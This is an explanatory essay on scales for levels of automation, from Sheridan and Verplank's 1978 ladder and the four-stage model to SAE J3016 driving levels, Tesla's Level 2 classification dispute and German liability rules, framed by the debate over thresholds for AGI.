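# Levels of automation and the threshold for calling an AI system general or superintelligent

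## Levels, thresholds and the first scales of automation

NDTV (2026) reported that in November 2026 Elon Musk said superintelligence had arrived, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there was still no level-5 self-driving car. Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability. Level 5 is the top level on the engineers' scale for automated driving; a car at that level could drive itself on any road a person could manage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly human breadth and level of ability. Applying any of these labels requires a scale and a threshold, the point on the scale where the label begins to apply. Nobody has agreed on the threshold for AGI or superintelligence, as NDTV notes, and researchers also differ on how to measure progress towards it.

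Scales of this kind are older than the current debate about AI. Two engineers drew up the best-known early one in 1978, for underwater robots. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have since revised it, tested it and in some cases tried to get rid of it. Many of the problems with the term "AGI" first appeared with these automation scales, in a form that people could measure.

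### Automation, autonomy, capability and generality

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the differences between level of automation, autonomy, capability and generality. A level of automation is a grade for how work is divided between person and machine. Here, the machine steers and sucks up dust, while its owner picks up the socks beforehand and empties the bin afterwards. Autonomy is how far a machine may act without a person directing or approving each step. The owner may let the vacuum start at noon in an empty flat, or may start it by hand and stay in the room, so its autonomy can change while the machine stays the same. Capability is what the vacuum can do when tested, on a thick carpet for instance, whatever its owner normally permits. Generality is the range of tasks it can do, which is small and would stay small even if the vacuum became excellent at cleaning floors, because it still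 couldn't clean windows.

Generality is also distinct from performance, which is how well a system does a task, usually in comparison with people. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next word, as general but barely articulate. Deciding which of the two was more advanced requires weighing breadth against skill, and there is no standard way to do that.

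### Naming, ranking and drawing a line

A nominal scale sorts things into kinds without ranking them, as with blood groups A, B, AB and O. An ordinal scale also ranks them. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, puts topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10 because each scratches the one before. The numbers give only the order, not the size of the gaps. Corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, while diamond is nearly four times as hard as corundum. On an ordinal scale, it makes sense to say that a system has moved up, but not that level 4 is twice as far along as level 2, and an average of several grades is hard to interpret. Somebody who numbers a list of kinds is claiming that they have an order, often without arguing for it.

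Thresholds raise a different problem, which philosophers call the heap paradox. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. Repeating that step enough times leads to the conclusion that a million grains are not a heap, which is false. Philosophers still dispute where the reasoning fails. In practice, when a quantity grows gradually and the word has no built-in cut-off, anyone who needs an exact line, such as for a law or a bet, has to choose one. Drawing the line at two grains would be a mistake about what "heap" means, but within a wide middle range the choice depends on what the line is for.

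Human-level intelligence seems to be an arbitrary line on a gradual scale. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Ben Goertzel, one of the pioneers of AGI research, told Musser. Musser thinks AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties, so people who draw a precise line have merely "decided enough is enough". That is a little too strong as a general rule, since water warms gradually but nobody chose its boiling point. A line on a gradual scale is easier to justify if there is evidence that something else changes sharply at the same place.

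The people who coined the term AGI were not trying to set a threshold. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, in an article about automated arms production and the risks of technology, but hardly anybody noticed for eight years. Another group independently arrived at the better-known coinage. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology and business site Huxiu, these researchers set out in 2001 to write a book about the field's original ambition, a machine with the whole of human intelligence. By then "artificial intelligence" covered chess programs and spam filters. The group considered "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence" for the title but liked neither. Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and would later co-found DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" by email, and the name stuck in 2002. Goertzel co-edited the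 book. Around 2005 Gubrud surprised the group by pointing out in an online discussion that he had used the phrase first. Legg and Goertzel's circle used "general" to mark a difference in kind from narrow programs, and left open how general a system had to be and how good at each task.

### Ten levels for an underwater robot

The 1978 scale came out of research on undersea work. Divers were risking their lives near the limits of depth, and no robot could do one-off seabed repairs by itself. Remote-controlled vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms were clumsy, but computers were becoming small and cheap enough to help. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how an operator and a computer could share control of such a vehicle.

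An experimental arm at their laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology illustrates what "between them" meant, since neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes it well. The operator taught the arm to take a nut off a bolt by moving it through the task and recording positions and commands. The computer could then repeat the routine at the press of a button. It gripped the nut, turned it and pulled, and if the nut did not come off, it went back and turned it again. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

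Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. Their table ran to three pages, and most later writers know it from a condensed version that *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made standard. A paraphrase follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
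| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

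A route planner that shows three ways home is at level 3. It is at level 5 if it picks one and waits for the driver to tap the screen to approve it, and at level 6 if it sets off unless the driver objects within ten seconds.

The scale ranks how much control a person keeps over a decision. Between levels 2 and 4, the computer offers fewer and fewer options. Levels 5 and 6 differ in whether the person's silence counts as refusal or consent. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told after the computer has acted. The scale mixes the division of work with permission to act and does not measure capability. A machine at level 9 therefore need not be more capable than one at level 7, and even a very poor machine can operate at level 10 if someone allows it.

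### Four stages instead of one ladder

Most of the ten levels concern the choice of an action, but a computer can also help before and after that choice. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens published a revision that grades four stages separately. The stages are gathering information (a hospital monitor draws attention to an abnormal pulse), analysing it (a system combines several signs into a diagnosis), choosing an action (a system recommends a treatment) and carrying it out (an automatic infusion pump delivers a drug). Each stage can range from manual to fully automatic, and a high grade at one does not require a high grade at the next, so a doctor can use a fully automatic diagnosis but choose the treatment alone.

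Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model for designers deciding what to automate and how far. They argued that automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work, so designers should judge each choice first by how it affects people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency, and skills, which can be lost through disuse.

A car's collision-warning system shows what the four grades add. Radar or a camera measures the distance to the car ahead many times a second. The software divides that distance by the closing speed to get the time to impact, so 30 metres at 15 metres per second gives two seconds, and it sounds an alarm when the time falls too low. The driver decides whether to brake or swerve, and then does it. Older cruise control, which only holds a set speed, has nearly the opposite profile.

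| Stage | Collision warning | Simple cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: tracks the car ahead | Low: reads the car's own speed |
| Analysing it | High: works out the time to impact | Manual: the driver judges the traffic |
| Choosing an action | Manual: the driver decides what to do | Low: picks the throttle setting for a speed that the driver chose |
| Carrying it out | Manual: the driver brakes or steers | High: works the throttle |

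If manual scores 0, low 1 and high 2, both systems total 4, which hides an important difference in what happens when a driver looks away. The warning aid alone sounds an alarm but does not brake, while cruise control alone holds the car's speed even if something is in front. Adding automatic emergency braking to the warning aid would change only its last two grades, and a single number could not show which grades had changed.

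### What happens when the automation stops

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey used a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, to try to find out whether these grades predict anything. They first had to define "more automation" across four stages. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level within a stage or reached a later stage. This rule cannot rank two systems when one is higher at an early stage and the other reaches further into the later ones, as with the warning aid and the cruise control. Ranking them would require a scale with measured distances, and Onnasch and colleagues doubted that anybody could build one. None of the experiments they pooled involved such a comparison.

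The team found 18 experiments, from 1990 onwards, that compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as air traffic control, process control and supervising drones. In most of them the participants were students. Because the original papers seldom reported effect sizes, the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, treating two results as tied when the difference between them was not statistically significant.

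They then computed Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that runs from +1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). Tau is the number of pairs of conditions that are in the same order on both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. If an experiment has three degrees of automation and the highest does better than the other two, which tie, then two of the three pairs agree and one is tied. Tau is then 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

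While the automation worked, more of it was associated with better performance, with an average correlation (tau) of 0.51 across 16 experiments. When it failed and people had to take over by hand, more automation was associated with worse performance, with an average of −0.34 across nine experiments. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the tall tree that falls the farthest. People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline with more automation (an average of −0.29 across 11 experiments), though it rose in two of those experiments. Their reported workload fell slightly on average, but rose in some experiments.

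Onnasch and colleagues then picked out the six experiments in which the more automated condition crossed from the second stage to the third, that is, from analysing information to choosing an action. In these experiments, the benefit in normal operation was larger (0.68), and the harm after a breakdown was much larger (−0.90). They favoured the explanation that people lose track of what is going on when they only watch actions being chosen instead of choosing them themselves. They concluded that no middle level gives the benefits without the harms, contrary to earlier advice that medium automation is best. Where a breakdown would be serious, they recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

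If the result holds, a threshold there would be more than a convention, because the consequences change at that point. But the evidence is weaker than the figure of −0.90 suggests. That figure appears to be the average of only two experiments (−0.82 and −1.00), because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. The significance tests were also one-tailed, so they could detect an effect only in the expected direction. The overall result for taking back control had a p-value of 0.031, which would miss the usual 0.05 cut-off on a two-tailed test. The general pattern is believable and fits a long record of research on operators who drift out of the loop, but locating the boundary exactly will take more experiments.

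### The case against levels

By the time the meta-analysis appeared, a task force of the Defense Science Board had advised the US Department of Defense to give up on levels. The board is a committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense. The task force reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the department had paid for, most of them descendants of the 1978 ladder, and found them unhelpful to designers and even counter-productive. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) argues that the levels draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. They also suggest that a vehicle can run at one level for a whole mission, but a mission involves many functions at once. A drone may follow its route automatically while a person steers the camera by hand, which puts it at two levels at the same time. Programme managers who used the ladder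 as a development plan, with the next rung as the next goal, ended up with machines that had particular functions and coped badly with surprises.

The Defense Science Board proposed that designers, instead of using levels, specify whether a person or a computer does each task, for each role in the chain of command and each phase of the mission. It also proposed that they record their trade-offs, such as choosing a plan that is optimal in expected conditions but brittle in others.

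In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) extended the board's findings. They argued that "autonomy" conflates self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage by itself, with self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. These correspond closely to capability and autonomy in the vacuum cleaner example. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A mistake would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them in detail. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than its competence warrants. Since a machine can be low on one quality and high on the other, Bradshaw and colleagues concluded that levels are not consistently ordinal, meaning that it is not always clear which of two actions belongs at a higher level. If they are right, the problem is more serious than lost detail,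 because a threshold has no definite "above" and "below" on a scale without a settled order.

Critics also objected that a level means little unless the setting is specified. For example, a household thermostat that runs a living room unaided would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. They added that levels describe how to divide a job between operator and machine, while many of the hard problems concern teamwork, such as whether the operator can tell what the machine is doing and what it will do next.

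Defenders of levels can fairly answer part of this criticism, partly from the board's own text. In a passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, the task force wrote that Sheridan's levels had served to describe what was going on in a system, but that people often misread them as a set of stepping stones. That criticizes a use of the scale. Grading each function separately, stage by stage, also accounts for the drone that is at two levels at once, though it gives up the single number that made the scale attractive to managers.

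Levels have also been useful in laboratory experiments. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, varied the level while keeping the task the same. When the computer carried out the actions, operators gained most in normal running but recovered worst from failures. This agrees with the lumberjack effect, although it emphasizes the fourth stage rather than the third, which Onnasch and colleagues emphasized. Such findings can guide designers, contrary to the charge that levels offer no guidance.

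Researchers were still arguing years later about whether levels of automation hold up outside the laboratory. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* recounts that David Kaber opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* by going back to Sheridan and Verplank. Kaber wanted research to move beyond constrained, artificial tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed in their reply, but concluded from twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control that models of this family had been of little use in predicting how people performed. Their conclusion is compatible with the laboratory evidence. A level can accurately describe who does what in one function at one moment, and can even help predict how students will cope with a simplified task, without predicting how an experienced crew will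 handle a serious problem at a plant.

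## The six levels of driving automation

The level 5 that LeCun mentioned comes from a standard for road vehicles published by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. The standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Like the ten-level scale for underwater robots, it grades how a person and a machine share a job, but it covers only driving on public roads and spells out what that includes.

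### What counts as driving

SAE International divides driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort. Strategic effort includes deciding where to go, when to leave and which route to take. Tactical effort includes choosing a speed, checking the mirrors and overtaking, and operational effort includes the small corrections to the steering and pedals that drivers make almost without thinking. SAE counts only the tactical and operational parts as the dynamic driving task. The task has six subtasks: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road and recognising what is there, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn or signals.

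The standard refers to watching the road and responding to it as object and event detection and response. A driver does this when they see a ball roll out between parked cars, realise that a child may follow, and brake. In SAE International's interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, called it the tough part of the engineering problem. She said engineers could already automate steering and speed, but not complete event detection and response. Her committee also could not find a correct way to show detection and response on SAE's public chart.

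A system also has to keep doing its share of the driving, whether or not anything is happening on the road. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so it does not count as driving automation. Simple cruise control can hold a speed for hours, but it does not count either, because it does not react to anything outside the car. A car with only simple cruise control and a collision warning is therefore at Level 0, even though both devices have a fair amount of automation under the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues.

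Fallback is the response when a system can no longer do its part, because something has broken or the car is leaving the conditions the system can handle. A person who performs the fallback may carry on driving. An automated system performs it by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. In an example from SAE International, a driverless vehicle that develops a fault in a city centre turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. A system can drive well without being able to stop safely after a failure.

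The operational design domain is the set of conditions that engineers designed a feature for, such as road types, places, weather, light and speeds. In one hypothetical example in the standard, a driverless lorry's domain is a seaport and a fixed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away, in daytime only. All the conditions must hold at once, so at midnight the lorry is outside its domain even if it is on the right road.

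### Five questions and six levels

A short series of questions is enough to work out a level:

1. Does the system steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, it is at Level 0.
2. Does it do both at the same time? If it does only one, it is at Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching of the road and responding? If not, it is at Level 2.
4. When it fails or leaves its domain, can it always reach a minimal risk condition without a person? If not, it is at Level 3.
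5. Does it work only in a limited domain? If so, it is at Level 4. If not, it is at Level 5.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
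| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Levels 1 and 2, a person is still driving, however little their hands and feet have to do. At Level 3, the person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may look away from the road but has to take over when the system asks. SAE International compares this readiness to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without watching it. At Levels 4 and 5, everyone in the vehicle is a passenger.

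Some Level 3 cars may be able to pull over by themselves where the road has a free shoulder. They are still Level 3 if they cannot also reach a minimal risk condition on a bridge with no shoulder, because Level 4 requires the system to do so whenever necessary.

The first four questions are about who does what, while the fifth is about where and when. SAE International acknowledges that these dimensions are independent and that it merged them into one scale for simplicity, so a level by itself gives little idea of how hard a system was to build. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind barriers. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is a much greater technical achievement. An accurate description of a system at Levels 1 to 4 therefore needs both its level and its domain.

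### Four cases

Adaptive cruise control keeps a gap to the car ahead by accelerating and braking. It controls speed but does not steer, so it is at Level 1. It detects only what it needs to hold the gap, and the driver must watch for everything else, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. If the system lets the gap shrink in a bend, the driver brakes, and if it stops working, the driver takes over the speed at once. If the driver also turns on lane centring, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, which is Level 2.

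Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision, is at Level 2. When Wendling discussed it in 2021, Tesla checked that drivers were attentive by sensing their hands on the steering wheel, and some drivers defeated the check by hanging a weight on the wheel. The level does not depend on whether drivers must hold the wheel, however. Super Cruise, from General Motors, allows them to let go and monitors their faces with a camera, and SAE International's interview with Wendling also puts it at Level 2. Its driver still has to notice if another car cuts in or something falls off a lorry. A popular shorthand for the levels is therefore slightly misleading. Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a short guide from the Russian business newspaper, labels Level 2 "hands off", Level 3 "eyes off" and Level 4 "mind off". The "eyes" and "mind" labels correspond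 roughly to J3016's criteria, but J3016 has no criterion about hands.

Carmakers often sell their more advanced supervised systems as "Level 2+". Wendling rejected the term, insisting that "there are no in-betweens". A system that does all the driving except when it makes a mistake needs an attentive driver, so it is at Level 2.

A traffic-jam system shows what changes at Level 3. On a motorway in slow, dense traffic, it steers, controls speed and monitors the road, while the person in the driver's seat can do something else. If it reaches a crash scene that it cannot handle, it sends the person a request to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. It sends the same request when the jam clears, because fast traffic is outside its domain. SAE International also expects the person to react without a request to a fault that anyone would feel, such as a burst tyre, but not to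 notice that the glass has dropped out of a wing mirror. Wendling explained that because people need time to take over, the system has to manage any emergency that leaves no time for a handover.

If the person ignores the request to take over, the car may stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy rather than fallback, so it does not raise the feature to Level 4. A Level 4 vehicle may also stop in its lane to reach a minimal risk condition, and somebody watching from the roadside could not tell the two cases apart. The difference is whether the designers were relying on a person to respond.

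Honda was the first company to sell a Level 3 car, in 2021, according to Kommersant. Level 3 systems have not become common since. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that the versions from Mercedes-Benz and BMW cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. BMW is removing its system from the updated 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its system from two models. Both companies are selling more advanced Level 2 systems. Customers may reasonably prefer these because they work on most roads, even though the driver must supervise them.

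A driverless taxi that serves only certain cities is at Level 4. Kommersant credits Waymo, a sister company of Google, with the first such service, in 2020. The taxi steers, controls its speed, watches the road, and stops safely by itself if something breaks. Passengers take no part in the driving, and the taxi may travel empty between fares. But it works only in the places and conditions for which its developers designed it. SAE International explains that a system that operates a vehicle without a driver is not at Level 5 if its domain is limited.

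You can tell very little about a vehicle's level from an empty driver's seat. With one kind of Level 2 parking feature, the driver gets out and holds down a button on the key while the empty car moves into a space. The driver watches the car's path and releases the button to stop the car if something, such as a dog, runs in front. A vehicle with nobody aboard can also be at Level 3, if someone elsewhere is ready to take over by remote control. With a Level 4 motorway feature, the person in the driver's seat may be asleep. They will have to drive again after the exit, but if they do not wake up, the car will stop safely without them.

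Remote staff complicate the taxi's classification. Wendling described a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked one, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in the control centre steers it past with a joystick, that is remote driving and the vehicle is at Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre, that is remote assistance and the vehicle is at Level 4. In SAE International's example of remote assistance, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a person looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to drive on.

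But a Level 4 vehicle can be driven remotely without changing its level if it has already completed the fallback alone. For example, if a delivery vehicle breaks down and parks itself safely, someone may then drive it back to the depot remotely. Level 4 therefore means that a vehicle can stop safely without human help, though it may need help to finish a trip. AVSC, a vehicle-safety consortium affiliated with SAE, has published guidance on training remote assistants for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles (AVSC, 2026).

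### What Level 5 requires

J3016 defines Level 5 as the "sustained and unconditional" performance of the entire dynamic driving task and of the fallback, without any expectation that a person will need to intervene. SAE International defines "unconditional" by comparison with a human driver. The system must be able to drive anywhere on its region's roads, and in all road conditions, where a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary car. Its designers may not exclude night, rain or difficult districts.

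The comparison with a typical driver also limits what Level 5 requires. A typical driver could not manage a white-out snowstorm, a flooded road or glare ice, so a Level 5 vehicle does not have to either. It may pull over and wait for conditions to improve.

A system that can drive on every road in the United States can also be at Level 5 if it stays out of Canada and Mexico for legal or business reasons, because the limit does not come from the technology. This is sensible, but the line between Levels 4 and 5 then depends partly on why a vehicle stays within a boundary. SAE International notes elsewhere that commercial considerations can also shape the domains of less capable systems. If a taxi company avoids a snowy city, a map of its service does not show whether its cars are unable to drive there or the company expects to lose money.

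The definition of Level 5 sets no maximum accident rate and does not require better driving than a typical person's. A Level 5 car may have a steering wheel, since J3016 allows for "dual-mode" vehicles that either the owner or the system can drive for a whole trip. A feature that a manufacturer designs for Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets one road it cannot handle.

Level 5 is still very demanding, because a system that excludes even one broad class of conditions stays at Level 4. SAE International justifies the distinction by the needs of people who cannot drive. Only a Level 5 vehicle could take them everywhere a driver can go, whereas a Level 4 city taxi leaves them without transport outside its area. According to Kommersant, no system had reached Level 5 by the beginning of 2026. Whether a system that came close had met the definition would be open to dispute,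 because "typically skilled", "reasonably" and "region of the world" are inexact and SAE provides no test to settle them.

### Description, ranking and features in use

SAE International presents J3016 as descriptive rather than normative. It sets no requirements, so classifying a feature as Level 3 because it depends on a person for fallback does not mean the feature is unsafe or "non-compliant". Wendling called the standard a convention that "could be other than it is". She thought its merit was that it was comprehensive and consistent, and pointed out that people need its vocabulary even to argue about it.

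SAE also describes the levels as nominal, not ordinal, so the numbers do not rank the levels by merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. Fractions such as 2.5 or 4.7 are wrong, as is calling a very capable Level 3 feature a "partial" Level 4, because these labels make it unclear whether the person or the system is responsible for a task.

The airport shuttle supports this claim for sophistication, and the retreat from Level 3 supports it for deployment. But each level from 1 upwards gives the system everything the level below does and adds something, so the levels are not mere names like blood groups. SAE International itself writes of "higher levels of driving automation" and lists a "step-wise progression" among its changes to an earlier German scale. It seems more accurate to call the levels ordinal, but only for how much of the driving a person can hand over.

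A level describes the driving feature in use, not the car. On one trip, a driver might use Level 1 adaptive cruise control on a country road, a Level 2 feature on a motorway, Level 3 in a traffic jam and Level 4 to park, and drive at Level 0 the rest of the time. The phrase "a Level 4 car" is accurate only for a vehicle that the automated system always drives, such as a driverless taxi.

The level also reflects the role the design gives a person, regardless of what the person does. Someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and someone who falls asleep with a Level 3 feature on is still the fallback-ready user. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do.

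SAE International avoids the word "autonomous". Engineers used it for systems with the ability and authority to decide independently, but people now apply it to almost any automated vehicle, including some that depend on outside communication for important functions. Even the most advanced driving systems go where their users tell them to.

### From BASt and NHTSA to the current edition

The scale grew out of a 2012 report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt). The report distinguished five degrees: driver only, assisted, partially automated, highly automated and fully automated. SAE International, which cites a version from July 2013, largely adopted them. Its main addition was a sixth level for driving without domain limits, since BASt's top degree corresponds to SAE Level 4. SAE also changed the names, which can cause confusion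 because "highly automated" on the German scale is Level 3, while SAE's "high driving automation" is Level 4.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued its own scale in May 2013, with levels from 0 to 4. It gave electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, as an example of Level 1. Its Level 4 covered vehicles that could drive themselves for an entire trip, so a driverless taxi limited to one city and a car at SAE's Level 5, which can drive anywhere, could both have been Level 4. The US Department of Transportation later used SAE's six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, as Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart* notes.

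SAE published the first edition of J3016 in January 2014. Later editions replaced its term "driving mode" with "operational design domain" because the older term was imprecise and left out many of the conditions that matter. A later edition, SAE International's *J3016_201609 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2016), excludes momentary safety systems from the scale because they do not change the driver's role. Electronic stability control, which NHTSA had placed at Level 1, therefore does not count as driving automation.

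SAE International's June 2018 edition of the standard, *J3016_201806 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, kept the six levels and the emphasis on sustained performance. Around that time, SAE also issued a new public chart that uses blue and green to separate systems that need human supervision from those that do not. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary report, describes how the standard started as a common technical vocabulary and gradually took more account of the people involved.

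In 2021 SAE revised the text jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in a working group with SAE International's partners from nine countries. The revision replaced much of the North American jargon, clarified the boundary between Levels 3 and 4, and separated remote driving from remote assistance, which Wendling called one of the thorniest issues. Earlier editions had limited the category of vehicles designed for driverless operation to Levels 4 and 5, but the 2021 edition also included Level 3 vehicles with a remote person on standby. According to SAE International's *SAE Update* (2021), the new edition also named Level 1 and 2 features "driver support systems" to distinguish them from the "automated driving systems" of Levels 3 to 5.

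The April 2021 edition is still current but under review, according to BSI's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the British standards body's catalogue entry for the equivalent ISO text. DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the German standards body's entry, lists a joint ISO and SAE project to replace the 2021 edition, which began in August 2023 and has reached the committee draft stage.

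## How a car comes to count as having reached a level

A car's manufacturer assigns its level, because only the manufacturer knows whether the design relies on a person to take over. An inspector who watched the car for a thousand hours would see where it went and whether it hit anything, but would not learn what its designers were relying on. SAE International therefore describes the levels as "assigned, rather than measured", since no complete set of tests could establish one. A level does not measure how safely the car drives.

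### A bad Level 4 car and a good Level 2 car

Under J3016, a vehicle's level depends on the design of the eventual product. Suppose a company is designing a taxi to run without a driver in one city, but the prototype brakes for shadows and a safety driver has to grab the wheel every few miles. The prototype is still at Level 4. SAE International says it is incorrect to call such a vehicle Level 2 simply because a test driver supervises it.

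Another manufacturer sells a car that steers, brakes and changes lanes almost flawlessly, but tells owners to watch the road at all times, so the car is at Level 2. If it makes a dangerous mistake once in 20,000 miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has to catch one mistake every two years and has little reason to pay attention the rest of the time. The lumberjack effect suggests that many people would miss it. The car and driver together might still be safer than the driver alone, but the car's level doesn't show whether they are. Most people would be better off in this car than in the Level 4 prototype.

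Classification matters for Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) describes eight crashes in federal records. Four are in the file for Level 4 driverless operation, and all four happened in Austin at 5 miles an hour or less and hurt nobody. The other four, in the Level 2 file, involved Cybercabs with steering wheels and test drivers. One of these cars was travelling at 53 miles an hour, and two of the four crashes caused minor injuries.

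If the test cars were running a feature Tesla designed to work without a driver, they would also be at Level 4 under J3016. Tesla may regard the supervised software as a separate feature, and it withheld its accounts of the four crashes as confidential. Anyone who read only the Level 4 file would conclude that Cybercabs had not injured anyone.

### Tesla's letters to the California DMV

In late 2020 Tesla gave some customers a feature for driving on city streets, as part of a package it calls "Full Self-Driving". The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for autonomous vehicles, wanted to know whether Tesla needed one. According to MotorBiscuit, the DMV's chief counsel noted that deploying fully autonomous features on public roads required a permit that Tesla did not hold.

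Tesla based its answer on J3016. Tesla's lawyer Eric Williams wrote that the feature "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability" and was therefore not autonomous under the DMV's definition (quoted in Zeus News, *Tesla Admits Current ‘Full Self-Driving Beta’ Will Always Be a Level 2*). One of the letters listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather (Axios, *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous*, 2021). In December, Williams added that Tesla did not expect changes that would make the system responsible for the entire dynamic driving task. The Deep Dive quotes his conclusion that even the final release would be at Level 2.

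Electrek pointed out that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was meanwhile saying the package would lead to a Level 5 system by the end of the year. DMV officials raised this with Tesla in a meeting on 9 March 2021, and the California DMV (2021) later released its notes and emails. According to the notes, quoted in Transport Topics' *Tesla Engineer Says Musk Overstated Tesla Autopilot Capability*, Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". Tesla's staff could not say whether that rate would get them to Level 5 by the end of the year.

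Because its feature was classified as Level 2, Tesla did not need a California permit to test or deploy autonomous vehicles. It also did not have to file the collision and disengagement reports that California then required of companies testing such vehicles. A disengagement occurred when a test driver took over or the system shut itself off. The classification also meant that Tesla's customers could supervise an unfinished system on public roads without the training California required of test drivers for autonomous vehicles.

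Tesla's answer was correct under J3016, since the feature did rely on the driver. But the name Full Self-Driving suggested otherwise. Transport Topics' *Tesla Gives Demo to California DMV Probing Self-Driving Claims* recounts that the DMV later accused the company of misleading consumers. NHTSA, the federal regulator, also accepted the classification. In a letter to Tesla, it used J3016's definition of the driving task and called Full Self-Driving a "partial automation system". A Level 2 classification does not keep a serious crash out of the federal records, because since 2021 NHTSA has required reports of certain crashes with Level 2 systems as well as with driverless ones.

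### Liability in Germany and the British test

SAE International notes that the roles in J3016 are technical and not legal. Since 2017, for example, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers to look away while a Level 3-type system is driving, as long as they stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts them or when the need is obvious. In J3016 such a person is a fallback-ready user, but German law still treats them as the driver.

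Suppose a Level 3 car runs into the car in front during a traffic jam while its driver is reading. The injured people can claim against the car's keeper, usually the owner, who is liable even if not at fault. The keeper's insurer normally pays. The law also presumes that the driver was at fault, but the driver can rebut this by showing that they used the system properly and had no reason to take over. If a defect in the system caused the crash, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. When an automated system causes the damage, the Act doubles the usual limits on the keeper's liability, to €10 million for deaths and injuries. It also requires the car to record when control passes between driver and system, because a claim may depend on a difference of a few seconds.

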